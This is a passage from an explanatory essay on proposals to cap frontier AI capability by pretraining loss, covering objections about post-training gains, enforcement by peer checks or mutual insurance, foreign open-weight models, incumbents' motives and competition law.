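OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's published figures started at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and have since dropped below 0.8. These figures are pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so they can be below 1.

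On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant, so a common objection to OpenAI's proposal is that models could keep improving in the later stages of training.

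Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index still rose an estimated 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35–75%. This suggests that a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so adopters would still have new models to race for. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

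### Enforcement, outsiders and incumbents

The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders can't see a model's training loss, so they would have to trust the developer's figures or be allowed to test the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies check one another's safety claims. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a stronger incentive, a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies. Each company would have money at stake in the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on good standards. Dattani co-founded AIUC and so has a business interest in AI insurance, but his proposal addresses a weakness of voluntary promises.

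Foreign companies are harder to include in an agreement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the common objection that an American pause would fail if Chinese companies continued, since they already make models near the frontier. One provider outside the agreement could restart the race between adopters. If the limit is 95 but a foreign model scores 99, the gap is 4 and switching is worth 12 to each firm, more than the harm of 10. Governments could forbid firms to use that model, but the ban would be hard to enforce if anyone could download it. OpenAI expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

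Critics also suspect the companies' motives. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Whether a limit would protect them depends on its design. A simple ceiling would hurt the leaders most, because they would have to stop while cheaper competitors caught up. But if exceeding the limit required expensive proof of safety, large companies would have an advantage over small ones that might not be able to afford it.

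An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break competition law, as the German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks did. Governments could reduce that risk by setting the limit themselves. Anthropic seems open to government involvement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that the company asked for mandatory checks on AI in November, when it delayed training its next model. Governments would still have to weigh the harm a limit prevents against what customers lose by not having the better model.
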